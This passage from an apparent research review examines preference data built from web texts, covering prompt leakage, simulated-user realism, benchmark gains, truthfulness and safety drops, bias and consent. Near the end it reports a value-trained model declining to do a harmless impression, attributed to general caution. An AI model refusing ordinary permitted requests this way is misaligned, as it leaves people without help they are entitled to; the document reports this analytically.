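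Language models may be poor at checking for such leaks. When Ma and colleagues had models classify the terms, the models agreed closely with one another (kappa 0.79) but only weakly with people (0.21 to 0.37). Models may treat terms familiar to them as common knowledge. Generating extra queries and selecting those without flagged terms removed 99% of the detected leaks, but this selection requires a record of what people asked about the same topic, which a developer starting from a web page doesn't have.

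Telling a model to imitate someone with less knowledge has little effect. In a pilot study for *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026), Balog and Bakken asked six models to answer questions as fifth-grade pupils would. Real pupils answered 68.7% correctly, and the models between 95.6% and 98.5%.

Simulated users can also behave unlike real ones in later messages. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant agreed with a user's claim. When another model judged the claim to be wrong, real users disputed the assistant's reply 12.2% of the time. A GPT model playing the user did so 58.1% of the time, so it often argued against the claim it was supposed to have made. Some other models reacted more like real users when contradicted, so the problem varies between simulators.

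The question about sedatives or carrier training, inferred from the post about the cats, also leaks information from its source. Someone who hasn't read the post may never have heard of carrier training and would more likely ask "How do I keep two cats calm on a train?" Because the generated question mentions carrier training, nearly every answer will discuss it. The preference pair can then teach the policy model to favour carrier training, but not to suggest it to someone who hasn't thought of it.

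The plainer question is more realistic, but the post will do little to help rank answers to it unless they differ on carrier training or sedatives. A more realistic prompt can therefore be a worse match for its source text.

### Does realism improve the trained model?

An unrealistic prompt might still be good training material. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related question in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained the same assistant, a small model with three billion parameters, with several simulated users. The assistant held conversations of up to five exchanges with each simulated user, language models scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to raise its scores. Only the simulated user differed between conditions.

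They evaluated the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real WildChat conversations. The win rates are against the assistant before this training:

| Simulated user during training | Win rate on WildBench |
|---|---|
| A model told to play a user | 55.4% |
| A real opening message, then a model playing the user | 59.9% |
| A model told to play a user with a particular personality | 61.3% |
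| A model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |

WildBench may favour the fine-tuned simulator, because both come from WildChat. Suh and colleagues therefore also ran a study with 283 people, who worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement and chose between two assistants' replies at each turn. The assistant trained with the simplest simulated user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained one, so it showed no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the one trained with the simplest simulated user.

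Using a newer and larger model to play the user gave no clear gain, so better language skills did not make up for the lack of realism. But when Suh and colleagues fine-tuned user simulators on real messages, the assistant's win rate on WildBench rose from 68.4% with a 14-billion-parameter simulator to 75.0% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

The closest test of prompt realism compares simulated with real opening messages. The assistant trained with real openings won 55.2% of direct comparisons on WildBench, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, which is a modest but clear gain. Because the simulated users' goals also came from WildChat conversations, the comparison mainly tests the effect of how people phrase an opening request and how much they reveal in it. It doesn't test the effect of unrealistic topics, like those in the Warsaw questions.

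The fine-tuned simulator's advantage probably came mostly from later turns. The assistant trained with it beat the one trained with real opening messages in 60.0% of comparisons, even though the simulator wrote its own openings. When Suh and colleagues tested both assistants with the fine-tuned simulator, the gap between them widened as conversations went on. Preference pairs built from single prompts have no later turns, so they benefit less from realistic users.

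The benefit also depends on the task. The fine-tuned simulated user raised the share of requirements the assistant met by 12.9 points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing compared with the simplest one, but made no significant difference in mathematics or coding. A mathematics question has the same correct answer even if its wording is stilted, while a good answer to an open-ended request depends much more on what the person wants. Tan and colleagues' prompts are mostly open-ended, so realism could matter for them even without later turns. A developer could test this by having a model fine-tuned on real opening messages rewrite the generated prompts, then building preference pairs from both versions with the same source texts, policy model and reward model.

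## Do models trained on this data get better?

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test. They built preference pairs from two sets of about 60,000 prompts, one inferred from web texts and the other taken from UltraFeedback. The policy model wrote the answers to both sets, and Prometheus 2 ranked them. For the web-derived prompts, Prometheus 2 used the source texts as references. UltraFeedback's prompts have no source texts, so those answers were ranked without references.

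Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 17.1% to 35.9% after DPO on the web-derived data, compared with 26.6% after DPO using UltraFeedback's prompts. Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. They also tried starting from Mistral-Nemo, a larger model from 2024, and from a Mistral 7B base model with only supervised fine-tuning.

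| Starting model and training method | Before | UltraFeedback | Web-derived | Difference between the two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 17.11% | 26.56% | 35.93% | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO | 17.11% | 29.16% | 32.15% | 2.99 |
| Mistral 7B base, DPO | 7.32% | 15.60% | 17.57% | 1.97 |
| Mistral 7B base, SimPO | 7.32% | 14.84% | 16.95% | 2.11 |
| Mistral-Nemo, DPO | 44.64% | 52.81% | 54.99% | 2.18 |

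Models trained on the web-derived data had higher win rates in all five comparisons, but four of the differences are only 2 to 3 points. With 805 test questions, each win rate has a standard error of roughly 1 to 1.7 points, so chance could explain any one of the smaller differences. Chance is less likely to explain all of them, although the comparisons are not independent because they use the same questions. A developer with a different model should expect a gain closer to 2 or 3 points than to 9.

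Correcting for length also matters. In the SimPO comparison on Mistral-7B-Instruct, the model trained on UltraFeedback had the higher uncorrected win rate, 32.9% to 30.3%, but its answers were much longer, averaging 2,338 characters against 1,844.

Tan and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on different amounts of web-derived data. With the better-rated texts, its win rate was 20.5% with 3,200 prompts, 28.7% with 12,800 and 32.2% with 25,600. The model did slightly better with 12,800 of these prompts than with 60,000 from UltraFeedback.

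In another experiment, they split the 60,000 web-derived prompts into three parts and trained in three rounds, with the updated model writing new answers each time. The win rate rose to 30.9%, then 34.1%, then 37.5%. Answers grew from 1,676 characters before training to 2,587 after the third round, so most of the small advantage over one round of training came with much longer answers.

### Prompts, references and reward models

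The web-derived data differed from UltraFeedback in both its prompts and its references. To separate the effects of these differences, Tan and colleagues also ranked the answers to the web-derived prompts without the source texts. They then repeated the experiments with Skywork, which ranked near the top of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

| Reward model | Prompts | Source text as reference? | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length (characters) |
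|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus 2 | Web-derived | Yes | 35.93% | 33.05% | 1,705 |
| Prometheus 2 | Web-derived | No | 31.12% | 30.72% | 2,072 |
| Prometheus 2 | UltraFeedback | No | 26.56% | 24.39% | 1,750 |
| Skywork | Web-derived | Yes | 16.12% | 17.08% | 2,396 |
| Skywork | Web-derived | No | 14.75% | 15.04% | 3,437 |
| Skywork | UltraFeedback | No | 30.85% | 28.62% | 1,821 |

With Prometheus 2, changing the prompts raised the length-controlled win rate by 4.6 points, and adding the references raised it by another 4.8. Without the correction for length, the prompts added 6.3 points and the references only 2.3, so part of the references' benefit came from making answers shorter. Shorter answers are useful in themselves, but a developer might get some of this benefit more easily by penalising length.

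The generated prompts may have helped because they seem closer to AlpacaEval's questions than UltraFeedback's prompts are. A model trained on similar questions should do better on the test, but the advantage may not extend to other requests. Researchers could test this explanation by training on a subset of UltraFeedback that is equally close to AlpacaEval.

Another possible explanation is that the policy model learned more from prompts it had written itself. This is unlikely, because when Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the questions instead, the length-controlled win rate hardly changed and the uncorrected rate rose slightly, from 33.1% to 34.0%.

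Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that a stronger generator helps only up to a point in pre-training too. They had Gemma 3 models of five sizes turn web pages into mathematics problems, then trained small models from scratch on a mixture of these problems and ordinary web text. The average score over 12 benchmarks was 13.8 with a generator of 270 million parameters, 15.3 with one billion and 14.8 with 27 billion. A more complicated rewriting task did benefit from a four-billion-parameter generator. If this carries over to instruction inference, a small model should be enough for a direct request, while imagining a user first may require a larger one.

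### The Skywork results

With Skywork as the reward model, training on the web-derived prompts slightly lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score, to 14.8% without the source texts and 16.1% with them. UltraFeedback's prompts apparently raised it to 30.9%. If so, the advantage of the web-derived prompts depends entirely on the reward model.

The UltraFeedback figure is doubtful, however, because all three numbers in that row exactly match the first round of the three-round experiment. One of the two rows is probably a copying error. The numbers fit the three-round experiment better, because its first round used about 20,000 web-derived prompts and 30.9% lies between the results for 12,800 and 25,600 prompts. Tan and colleagues write that Prometheus 2 did better than Skywork in every setting, which contradicts the UltraFeedback row. But they also blame Skywork's poor results on unfamiliar prompts,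 which makes sense only if Skywork did well with UltraFeedback's prompts.

If the row is correct, UltraFeedback's prompts with Skywork nearly match the web-derived prompts with Prometheus 2 and no references. If it is wrong, the two sets of prompts can't be validly compared under Skywork. Either way, the web-derived rows show that a reward model that scores high on a standard test can produce harmful training data.

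One reason may be length, which averages 3,437 characters. Tan and colleagues prefer the shorter answer only when scores tie. Ties are common with Prometheus 2's whole-number scores, but Skywork gives much finer scores, so the rule would seldom apply.

### Books, people and harder problems

To test training for a particular subject, Tan and colleagues made preference data from Goodreads reviews and trained a model on it. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote the test questions from book reviews, and GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's answers with those of four other models.

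| Compared with | Goodreads model wins | Ties | Goodreads model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model before preference training | 39.6% | 45.5% | 14.9% |
| A model trained on UltraFeedback's prompts | 26.8% | 55.7% | 17.5% |
| A model trained on Goodreads prompts without references | 27.1% | 55.5% | 17.4% |
| A model trained on general web texts with references | 26.3% | 54.5% | 19.3% |

The Goodreads model won more comparisons than it lost against all four models, but more than half of its comparisons with the other trained models were ties. Its leads over the model trained without references and the UltraFeedback model were almost the same. This suggests that questions about books helped little unless the reward model was given the reviews. The result is also the best evidence that references help with genuine user-generated content, since the main corpus included encyclopaedias and program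 code.

The test questions were generated from reviews in much the same way as the training questions, so a model could get better at answering generated questions about books without becoming more useful to someone choosing a novel.

Tan and colleagues report their most surprising gain on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, intend and feel. They tested it with the theory-of-mind part of BiGGen Bench, where language models score each answer from 1 to 5. Mistral-7B-Instruct's average score across three judges rose from 3.65 to 4.16 after DPO on the web-derived data, above Claude 3 Opus at 4.07 and Llama 3 70B at 3.98.

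A model with seven billion parameters is unlikely to understand people better than Claude 3 Opus, so the scores probably reflect style as well as ability. The size of the gain also depends on the judge. Scores rose by 0.68 with a judge that is a larger relative of Prometheus 2, the reward model used in training, but by 0.45 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.42 with GPT-4.

Some of the improvement seems specific to the web-derived data. In a separate evaluation with the Prometheus judge, the theory-of-mind score was 3.66 before training, 3.79 with UltraFeedback's prompts and 4.30 with web-derived ones. Both datasets used Prometheus 2 as the reward model, so a judge bias towards responses that Prometheus prefers would not easily explain the difference between them. The averages across all nine abilities in BiGGen Bench were much closer, at 3.40, 3.27 and 3.43 respectively.

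The gains on other benchmarks were smaller, and some scores fell. All of these results compare Mistral-7B-Instruct before and after DPO on the web-derived data.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench, overall | 25.63 | 26.95 |
| WildBench, creative tasks | 42.07 | 46.56 |
| WildBench, planning and reasoning | 30.06 | 33.36 |
| WildBench, coding and debugging | 18.4 | 17.16 |
| Arena-Hard | 12.6 | 13.7 |
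| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 38.83 | 40.11 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 43.06 | 41.17 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 30.42 | 28.37 |

The WildBench results are especially relevant because WildBench's tasks come from real users' conversations. The model improved on creative and planning tasks but hardly at all overall, while its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 doubled. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large is consistent with the suspicion that the web-derived prompts suit AlpacaEval particularly well.

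GSM8K has only about 1,300 test problems, so the 1.9-point drop could be due to chance. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so its 2.1-point drop is less likely to be. The score on a test of truthfulness fell much further. Tan and colleagues give no UltraFeedback results for these three tests, so the losses could come from preference training in general. They suggest that the corpus had too few good texts on mathematics and code and that Prometheus 2 could not judge reasoning well.

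### Training on SynthQuestions

In the DPO comparison by Zhu and colleagues, SynthQuestions also had the best result on Arena-Hard. The table shows how many points each of the four prompt sets added to the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate and the Arena-Hard score.

| Prompts used for DPO | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| MAmmoTH2 | +9.3 | +0.2 |
| GenQA | +9.4 | +2.0 |
| OpenHermes | +9.8 | +4.2 |
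| SynthQuestions | +14.7 | +9.4 |

Every set of prompts added at least 9.3 points on AlpacaEval 2. Most of the gain therefore came from what the sets shared, which were the answers from the much larger Llama 3 70B and the reward model's ranking. SynthQuestions added about five points more than the others. Using web text doesn't fully explain the difference, because MAmmoTH2's questions also come from web documents and that set added the least.

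The choice of prompts made more difference on Arena-Hard. Zhu and colleagues adapted their seven criteria for selecting instructions from this benchmark's own criteria. Before choosing their seeds, they removed human instructions that closely resembled questions in either benchmark. But the method still favours the kind of demanding request that Arena-Hard contains, so a good result there was to be expected.

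Their test of grounding, which used supervised training, also measured mathematics. The ungrounded instructions came from human examples alone.

| Instructions | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 15.63% | 58.30% |
| Full method, without the mathematics and code documents | 15.50% | 50.34% |
| No grounding, similar examples grouped together | 10.85% | 45.26% |
| No grounding, random examples | 10.64% | 43.77% |

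Llama 3 70B generated the ungrounded instructions, while Llama 3 8B generated the grounded ones. The grounded set gave better results even though it came from the weaker model, which strengthens the case for grounding. This is also consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that a stronger generator adds little.

Removing documents about mathematics and code lowered the GSM8K score by 8 points, more than half of the total benefit of 13 to 14.5 points, but had almost no effect on AlpacaEval 2. Developers can therefore influence which skills a model gains by choosing which subjects the documents cover.

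These results still can't separate the effect of the document from the effect of the imagined user and motive. Researchers could separate them by comparing these instructions with ones that the same model wrote directly from the same documents. If the direct instructions worked equally well, developers could skip the imagined user and save some computation.

The advantage over other datasets was also less consistent on newer models. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 100,000 examples from each dataset. The seven-billion-parameter model had a length-controlled win rate of 17.3% when trained on SynthQuestions and 16.1% when trained on OpenHermes. On the 14-billion-parameter model, OpenHermes was slightly ahead, 24.9% to 24.3%. SynthQuestions led on the larger model in uncorrected win rate, 22.2% to 13.2%, but that lead disappeared after correcting for length. SynthQuestions still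 did better in mathematics, scoring 45.0% on the MATH benchmark against 36.8% for OpenHermes.

On the smaller Qwen model, increasing the number of examples from 100,000 to 400,000 raised the length-controlled win rate only from 17.3% to 18.2%, a gain smaller than the standard error of about 1.1 points. The win rate without length control did not change.

### Are real users' prompts better?

UltraFeedback combines prompts from several existing datasets, so beating it doesn't show that web-derived prompts are as good as those real users write. Zhu and colleagues provide some evidence from supervised training of Llama 3 8B. The model reached a length-controlled win rate of 18.9% when trained on one million SynthQuestions examples, compared with 14.6% when trained on about 650,000 WildChat conversations.

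The two sets differed in their answers as well as their prompts, and answers can matter far more than prompts. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, kept real users' prompts from WildChat and had many open models write new responses. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B separately on 250,000 conversations from each of six of these models. The length-controlled win rate ranged from 13.4% to 41.0%, even though the prompts always came from the same source.

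Responses from Command R+, the largest of the six models at 104 billion parameters, led to the lowest win rate, and those from Qwen2.5-72B led to the highest. Even a Llama model with eight billion parameters led to a higher win rate than Command R+. Scores on tests with fixed answers varied much less. On MMLU-Pro, for example, they ranged from 29% to 33%. The choice of model that writes the responses therefore seems to affect style, or whatever else the judge rewards, more than knowledge.

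Most of WildChat's original answers came from GPT-3.5. If a better model had answered the same prompts, WildChat could easily have outperformed SynthQuestions. Feuer and Hegde used a different judge and Llama model, so their win rates aren't directly comparable with those of Zhu and colleagues, but their range of almost 28 points is much larger than the 4-point gap between the two datasets.

The 29,000 human instructions Zhu and colleagues selected as seeds allow a somewhat fairer comparison, because their answers were also new. Training on them gave a win rate of 16.8%. Training on the 100,000 generated instructions in the grounding test gave 15.6%, although Zhu and colleagues don't say whether they corrected that figure for length. Well-chosen human prompts may therefore improve a model more per example, but they are scarce.

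These comparisons all involve supervised training. To compare the prompts as preference data, researchers would need equal numbers of web-derived and real users' prompts, with the same policy model answering both sets and the same reward model ranking the answers. They should also test the resulting models on questions that favour neither set.

### Which parts of a preference dataset matter most?

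A preference dataset consists of prompts, answers and judgments, and changing one can obscure the effect of changing another. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, varied each part separately. They took prompts from ShareGPT and UltraFeedback, collected answers from 17 open models and scored them with large language models. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. None of the prompts came from instruction inference, but the results help explain the experiments that used it.

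In their final experiment, they added the improvements one after another, using 14,000 pairs each time. The scores are averages over five benchmarks or groups of benchmarks.

| Data | Average score | Gain from this step |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.03 | – |
| Ordinary preference data | 40.37 | 6.34 |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 42.15 | 1.78 |
| Better choice of answer pairs | 44.61 | 2.46 |
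| Better choice of prompts | 45.68 | 1.07 |

Choosing better prompts gave the smallest gain, about a fifth of the total improvement over ordinary preference data. This gain came from selecting prompts within an existing collection, so it doesn't measure the effect of replacing one source of prompts with another. The gain might also have been larger if He and colleagues had made this change first. Still, the result suggests that a developer with limited resources should improve the judging and the answer pairs before generating more prompts.

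He and colleagues chose prompts by how much the scores of their answers varied, with a limit of 1.5 on the variance. Suppose five models answer the question about sedatives and carrier training, and their answers score 6, 7, 7, 8 and 7 on a scale from 0 to 9. The variance is 0.4, so the prompt would pass. If the scores were 2, 8, 5, 9 and 6, the variance would be 6 and the prompt would fail.

They argue that answers of similar quality teach a model finer distinctions than pairs in which one answer is obviously bad. Prompts with low variance worked better, by an average of 2.2 points, than prompts that two language models had given the highest quality rating. The methods for web-derived prompts mostly rate the text or the question, so their developers could also try filtering by variance. This requires several answers per prompt, but the same answers can later form the preference pairs.

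Other results from He and colleagues bear on the design of web-derived data:

- **Difference in scores:** Pairs whose scores were 2 or 3 points apart worked best. They beat pairs at least 4 points apart by 5.4 points on average. Tan and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both pair the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, which may often make the contrast too easy.
- **Quality of the chosen answer:** Pairs in which the chosen answer scored at least 8 did better by 9.4 points than those in which it scored 6 or less.
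- **Source of the answers:** Pairing one answer from the policy model with one from another model worked better than using only the policy model's answers, by 2.6 points. However, the other model's answer must not always be the chosen one. When it was, the average on three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 15.9. This adds to the case against always choosing the source text over the policy model's own answer.

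He and colleagues also tested the choice of judge. Llama 3.1 70B, which writes out a score as text, produced better training data than a larger relative of the Skywork model that Tan and colleagues used. The difference was 1.4 points, although the larger Skywork model scored higher on RewardBench. This supports Tan and colleagues' warning about leaderboard results, but the difference is far too small to explain why their Skywork model failed on their web-derived prompts.

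The two studies disagree about whether averaging repeated scores helps. He and colleagues got better results from a single score, the model's most probable output, than from an average of five randomly sampled scores. Tan and colleagues found that averaging eight scores improved agreement with people and with GPT-4 Turbo. Tan and colleagues used a judge with seven billion parameters and a five-point scale, while He and colleagues used one with 70 billion and a ten-point scale. A weaker judge with fewer possible scores probably produces more ties and random errors, which averaging can reduce.

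### Newer judges and newer models

Nearly all the positive results depend on the preferences of a few language models. *LSC-DPO* (2026) gives a reason for caution by re-evaluating the Llama 3 8B base models that SimPO's developers had released. These models had improved on their supervised starting point on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, but on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, every preference-trained model scored below that starting point.

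Those models were not trained on web-derived prompts, and the change of benchmark may matter as much as the change of judge. But Tan and colleagues used much of the SimPO study's set-up and took their main evidence from the same two benchmarks. Re-evaluating their models with a current judge would take few resources and would show whether the advantage over UltraFeedback remains.

Peng and colleagues' *BridgeAlign* experiments provide some support with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. Models trained on SynthQuestions again did better than those trained on UltraFeedback, but only by one point on average.

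That comparison did not test web texts as references. Tan and colleagues' evidence for using them comes from Mistral models released in 2023 and 2024, with a seven-billion-parameter judge. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with model-written references, weak judges benefited far more than strong ones. A developer with a stronger judge may therefore gain much less from showing it the source text, unless the text contains information the judge has not learned.

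## What errors and values come in with the web text?

A source text may contain information that the judge has not learned, but nobody has checked whether it is true. Web pages also include dangerous advice and opinions that many readers reject. In Tan and colleagues' method, this material can affect both the generated prompt and the ranking of the answers.

### Truth

After DPO on the web-derived data, Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on TruthfulQA fell from 52.26 to 42.77. The test has 817 questions on topics where misconceptions are common, such as what happens to people who often crack their knuckles. With that many questions, each score has a standard error of less than 2 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the 9.5-point drop.

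Tan and colleagues suggest that the drop may be an "alignment tax", a loss of other abilities during alignment training. They report no TruthfulQA score for a model trained on UltraFeedback's prompts, so their results can't show whether the web texts caused the drop.

False claims in the texts are one possible cause. Suppose a post recommends a bowl of milk to settle a cat before a journey. This is a common belief, although many adult cats digest milk badly. If one of the policy model's answers also recommends milk, the post could make that answer more likely to be preferred. An unusual mistake is less likely to do harm, because the policy model would rarely write an answer containing it. The method therefore gives some protection against rare errors but little against common ones, which TruthfulQA measures. The answerability filter requires accurate information, but a model that has learned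 the misconception will accept the post.

The judge could also give too much weight to the reference. Prometheus 2 learned from reference answers that deserved full marks, so it may lower the score of a correct answer that contradicts a mistaken post. The rubric does little to prevent this. It lists accuracy as one of six qualities to consider, but none of its five score descriptions mentions factual errors.

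Even without a reference, a judge can favor confident detail that it cannot check, as it may have done with the figures in the journalism pair. A policy model trained on such pairs could learn that precise figures are preferred, whether or not they are correct. Pairs built from UltraFeedback's prompts could have the same effect.

The evidence is mixed on whether preference training generally makes models less truthful. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO lowered Qwen2.5-14B's TruthfulQA score to 47.2%, and attributes this to a lack of factual supervision. When the model was trained with a variant of DPO that takes factuality into account, a judge model rated the factuality of its answers at 8.96 out of 10, compared with 7.90 for ordinary DPO. Two smaller Qwen models gained about 1.6 points each.

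In *FocalPO* (2025), by contrast, DPO raised the average score over six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, compared with supervised training alone. The score on one of the tests may still have fallen, but the result suggests that DPO doesn't always greatly harm performance.

Tan and colleagues could narrow down the cause by running TruthfulQA on models they have already trained. If scores drop by a similar amount with UltraFeedback's prompts, the cause would probably be preference training or the judge. If they drop more with source texts as references than without them, the cause would probably be the references. To test the judge separately, researchers could insert known falsehoods into some references and count how often the judge chooses the false answer.

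### Safety

Tan and colleagues measured safety with two benchmarks, which gave different results. The SafetyBench score is the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly. In the safety part of BiGGen Bench, a judge model scores written answers.

| Training data for Mistral-7B-Instruct | SafetyBench | BiGGen Bench, safety |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 71.9 | 3.75 |
| UltraFeedback's prompts | 70.4 | 3.22 |
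| Web-derived prompts | Slightly above 71.9 | 3.20 |
| Web-derived prompts, with 1,000 unsafe texts added | 71.5 | Not reported |

The benchmarks can give conflicting results because recognising a safe answer is different from writing one. A model may correctly choose calling a vet over giving a cat human sleeping tablets, but still suggest a dose when asked how many tablets to give. Preference training changes what a model tends to write, and could easily leave its multiple-choice answers almost unchanged.

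Scores on BiGGen Bench fell by nearly the same amount with both sets of prompts, so the web texts are probably not the main cause. Prometheus 2 was the judge for both sets, and the published rubric gives the lowest score to a response "not aligned with the user's request". If the judge applied that description to sensible refusals, as it could, DPO would make the policy model more willing to comply with harmful requests.

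Tan and colleagues suspect that unsafe outputs come mainly from pre-training data. The model may well have learned the unsafe content there, but its score fell by more than half a point during preference training, so that training must have affected how often the model produces such content.

In the experiment with unsafe texts, they randomly selected 1,000 answers labelled unsafe in BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and added them to the source texts. The resulting model scored 0.2 to 0.9 points below the untrained one in each of the seven SafetyBench categories. They conclude that the method is robust to harmful content.

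This is a weak test of that claim. The unsafe texts made up at most about 1.6% of the collection, and Tan and colleagues don't report how many passed the answerability filter. A harmful reference also has little effect if the policy model refuses every time, because all the answers are then safe. Harmful texts served as references here, so they could raise the score of a harmful answer, whereas in SAFER-INSTRUCT they were always the rejected answers. Researchers could check how often the less safe answer became the chosen one.

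Tan and colleagues also argue that harmful content is rare. They cite a report by X, formerly Twitter, that 0.0123% of posts broke its rules in the first half of 2024, and research that found about 16% of Reddit users had published toxic posts. The first figure is a share of posts and the second is a share of users, and neither measures how much of the text in Dolma is harmful.

A scan of SynthQuestions gives a more direct estimate for one set of generated data. Zhu and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a model that detects potentially harmful content, on all one million items. It flagged 4.32%, or about 43,000. Most of these (3.60% of the dataset) were flagged as specialised advice, on subjects such as medicine, law and finance. The next largest categories were intellectual property at 0.158% and defamation at 0.151%. Even small categories contain hundreds of items, such as the roughly 360 (0.036%)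 flagged for child exploitation.

Zhu and colleagues planned to remove potentially harmful content before releasing the data. Removing everything that Llama Guard flags would also remove many useful questions about medicines and contracts. For these questions, it is more important to check that the preferred answer is correct and recommends professional help when needed. Even a plainly harmful request can be useful in preference data if the preferred answer refuses it.

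### Whose preferences does a web corpus hold?

Most writers of a web corpus are unknown, whereas Ouyang and colleagues knew which 40 contractors had judged their model's answers. The writers also don't represent the public, because a corpus contains more texts from people who publish frequently and none from people who only read. Dolma's general web pages, which Tan and colleagues used, are in English.

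People may also be more likely to write about unusual experiences. Suppose 1,000 owners sedate their cats for a journey and 50 of the journeys go badly. If one in ten owners writes a post after a bad journey, but only one in a hundred after a good one, there will be about 5 posts about bad journeys and 9 or 10 about good ones. About a third of the posts will then describe a bad journey, although only 5% of the journeys went badly. Sedatives would look far riskier than they are, even if every post were accurate.

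The quality rating that Tan and colleagues used is also biased towards practised writers and, because the top score is for ideas that "challenge conventional thinking", possibly towards unusual opinions. A hesitant post by someone with more relevant experience could easily score too low.

When two writers disagree about the same question, the result depends on how strongly the judge favours agreement with the reference. Suppose that, apart from agreement, an answer recommending a pan for steak would score 4.0 and one recommending a grill would score 3.5. The judge then adds a bonus $b$ to whichever answer agrees with the post. With a post in favour of grilling, the grill answer wins only if

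$$3.5 + b > 4.0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad b > 0.5$$

With a smaller bonus, the pan answer wins whichever post the judge reads, so the grill writer's opinion disappears from the data. With a larger bonus, both opinions remain in the data as pairs that rank the two answers in opposite orders, and DPO can turn a modest majority into an almost uniform recommendation. A third answer that presents both options could also win with either post. That would teach the model to be even-handed rather than to follow either writer's taste.

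A developer could reduce the conflict by including the writer's circumstances in the prompt. For example, a prompt that includes "I like a smoky flavour and don't mind an uneven crust" gives the policy model a reason to recommend the grill. The two posts would then lead to different prompts, and the model could learn to respond to what users say they like.

Tan and colleagues warn that their method could amplify biases in the texts, and they leave detecting and reducing these biases to future work. Their closest measurement is SafetyBench's category for unfairness and bias, where the untrained model scored 68.2, the UltraFeedback model 61.0 and the model with the added unsafe texts 67.4. These questions test whether a model recognises unfair statements, not which groups' opinions it has adopted.

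### Choosing documents for their values

A developer can instead begin with a document whose values are known. Padhi, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment from Unstructured Text*, did this at IBM Research with two documents. One was IBM's business conduct guidelines, a 46-page text on subjects such as conflicts of interest and harassment. The other was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Their method has five steps:

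1. A program divides the document into passages, 78 for the guidelines and 38 for the declaration.
2. A larger model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, writes questions about each passage and answers them from the passage alone.
3. The larger model selects passages that concern the document's values. It uses these to write questions about particular situations, each with one answer that is faithful to the passage and one that contradicts it.
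4. The model checks that the passage can answer each question and that the answers meant to be faithful are so.
5. Mistral-7B-Instruct trains on the answers from step 2, then goes through DPO with the faithful answers as chosen and the contradictory ones as rejected.

One published question is whether an IBM employee who learns of a planned takeover may buy shares in the other company before the announcement. The trained model's answer is no, because this would be insider trading. For such a question, the ranking of the two responses comes from a rule that anyone can look up and object to. No one could examine all the values in 60,000 web texts this way.

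Padhi and colleagues generated 164,000 preference pairs from the guidelines and 76,000 from the declaration. Both documents are short, so this comes to about 2,000 pairs per passage, and many of the pairs must address nearly the same points.

Prometheus 2 evaluated the models by comparing their answers to questions generated by the same process. The table shows each model's average win rate against the other models in the experiment. The versions with retrieval also received the most relevant passage when answering.

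| Model | Conduct guidelines | Declaration of Human Rights |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the raw document, with retrieval | 52.4% | 49.7% |
| Supervised training on generated answers | 60.3% | 64.9% |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 61.5% | 64.0% |
| Supervised training, then DPO, with retrieval | 39.0% | 47.8% |

Training on questions and answers worked better than training on the document's own text. Retrieval unexpectedly made the trained models worse, and Padhi and colleagues suggest that the retrieved passage may conflict with what the model has already learned.

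DPO added almost nothing, and its effect on the declaration was slightly negative. A simple explanation is the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. It was $10^{-8}$ for DPO, one seventieth of the rate that Zhu and colleagues used. The steps may have been too small for the preference pairs to change the model much, so the experiment provides little evidence about the pairs' quality.

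Padhi and colleagues also asked 36 people to compare answers to ten prompts about IBM's guidelines. The participants judged that the supervised model's answers followed the guidelines better than the original model's in 83.9% of comparisons. This is unsurprising because the original model had no access to the guidelines. The study did not include the DPO model.

Naming the document makes the choice of values explicit, but how the document applies to a new situation still depends on the larger model. After training on the declaration, the model declined to suggest pranks on someone using the toilet, which fits the right to privacy. It also declined to imitate Donald Trump and replied that it could not do impressions, although the original model had done one. The declaration protects freedom of expression and contains no rule against impressions, so the refusal may come from the larger model's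 general caution instead.

Someone also has to choose the document used for training. When the model trained on IBM's guidelines was asked about a colleague who reports incomplete hours on a client project, its answer was to notify a manager and IBM's lawyers. A trade union's handbook might contain advice to speak to the colleague first. Padhi and colleagues want developers to be able to adapt models to any value system, so their method leaves the choice of document to the developer.

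### Consent and privacy

People usually write reviews and forum posts for other people to read, and may not know that developers use their posts as training data. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this and call for consent and privacy safeguards. They took their texts from existing public collections, and describe no step for contacting the writers or removing personal information. Zhu and colleagues list the licences of the human conversation datasets they used, and mark one as unknown. A licence may permit the use of a collection without showing that each writer agreed.

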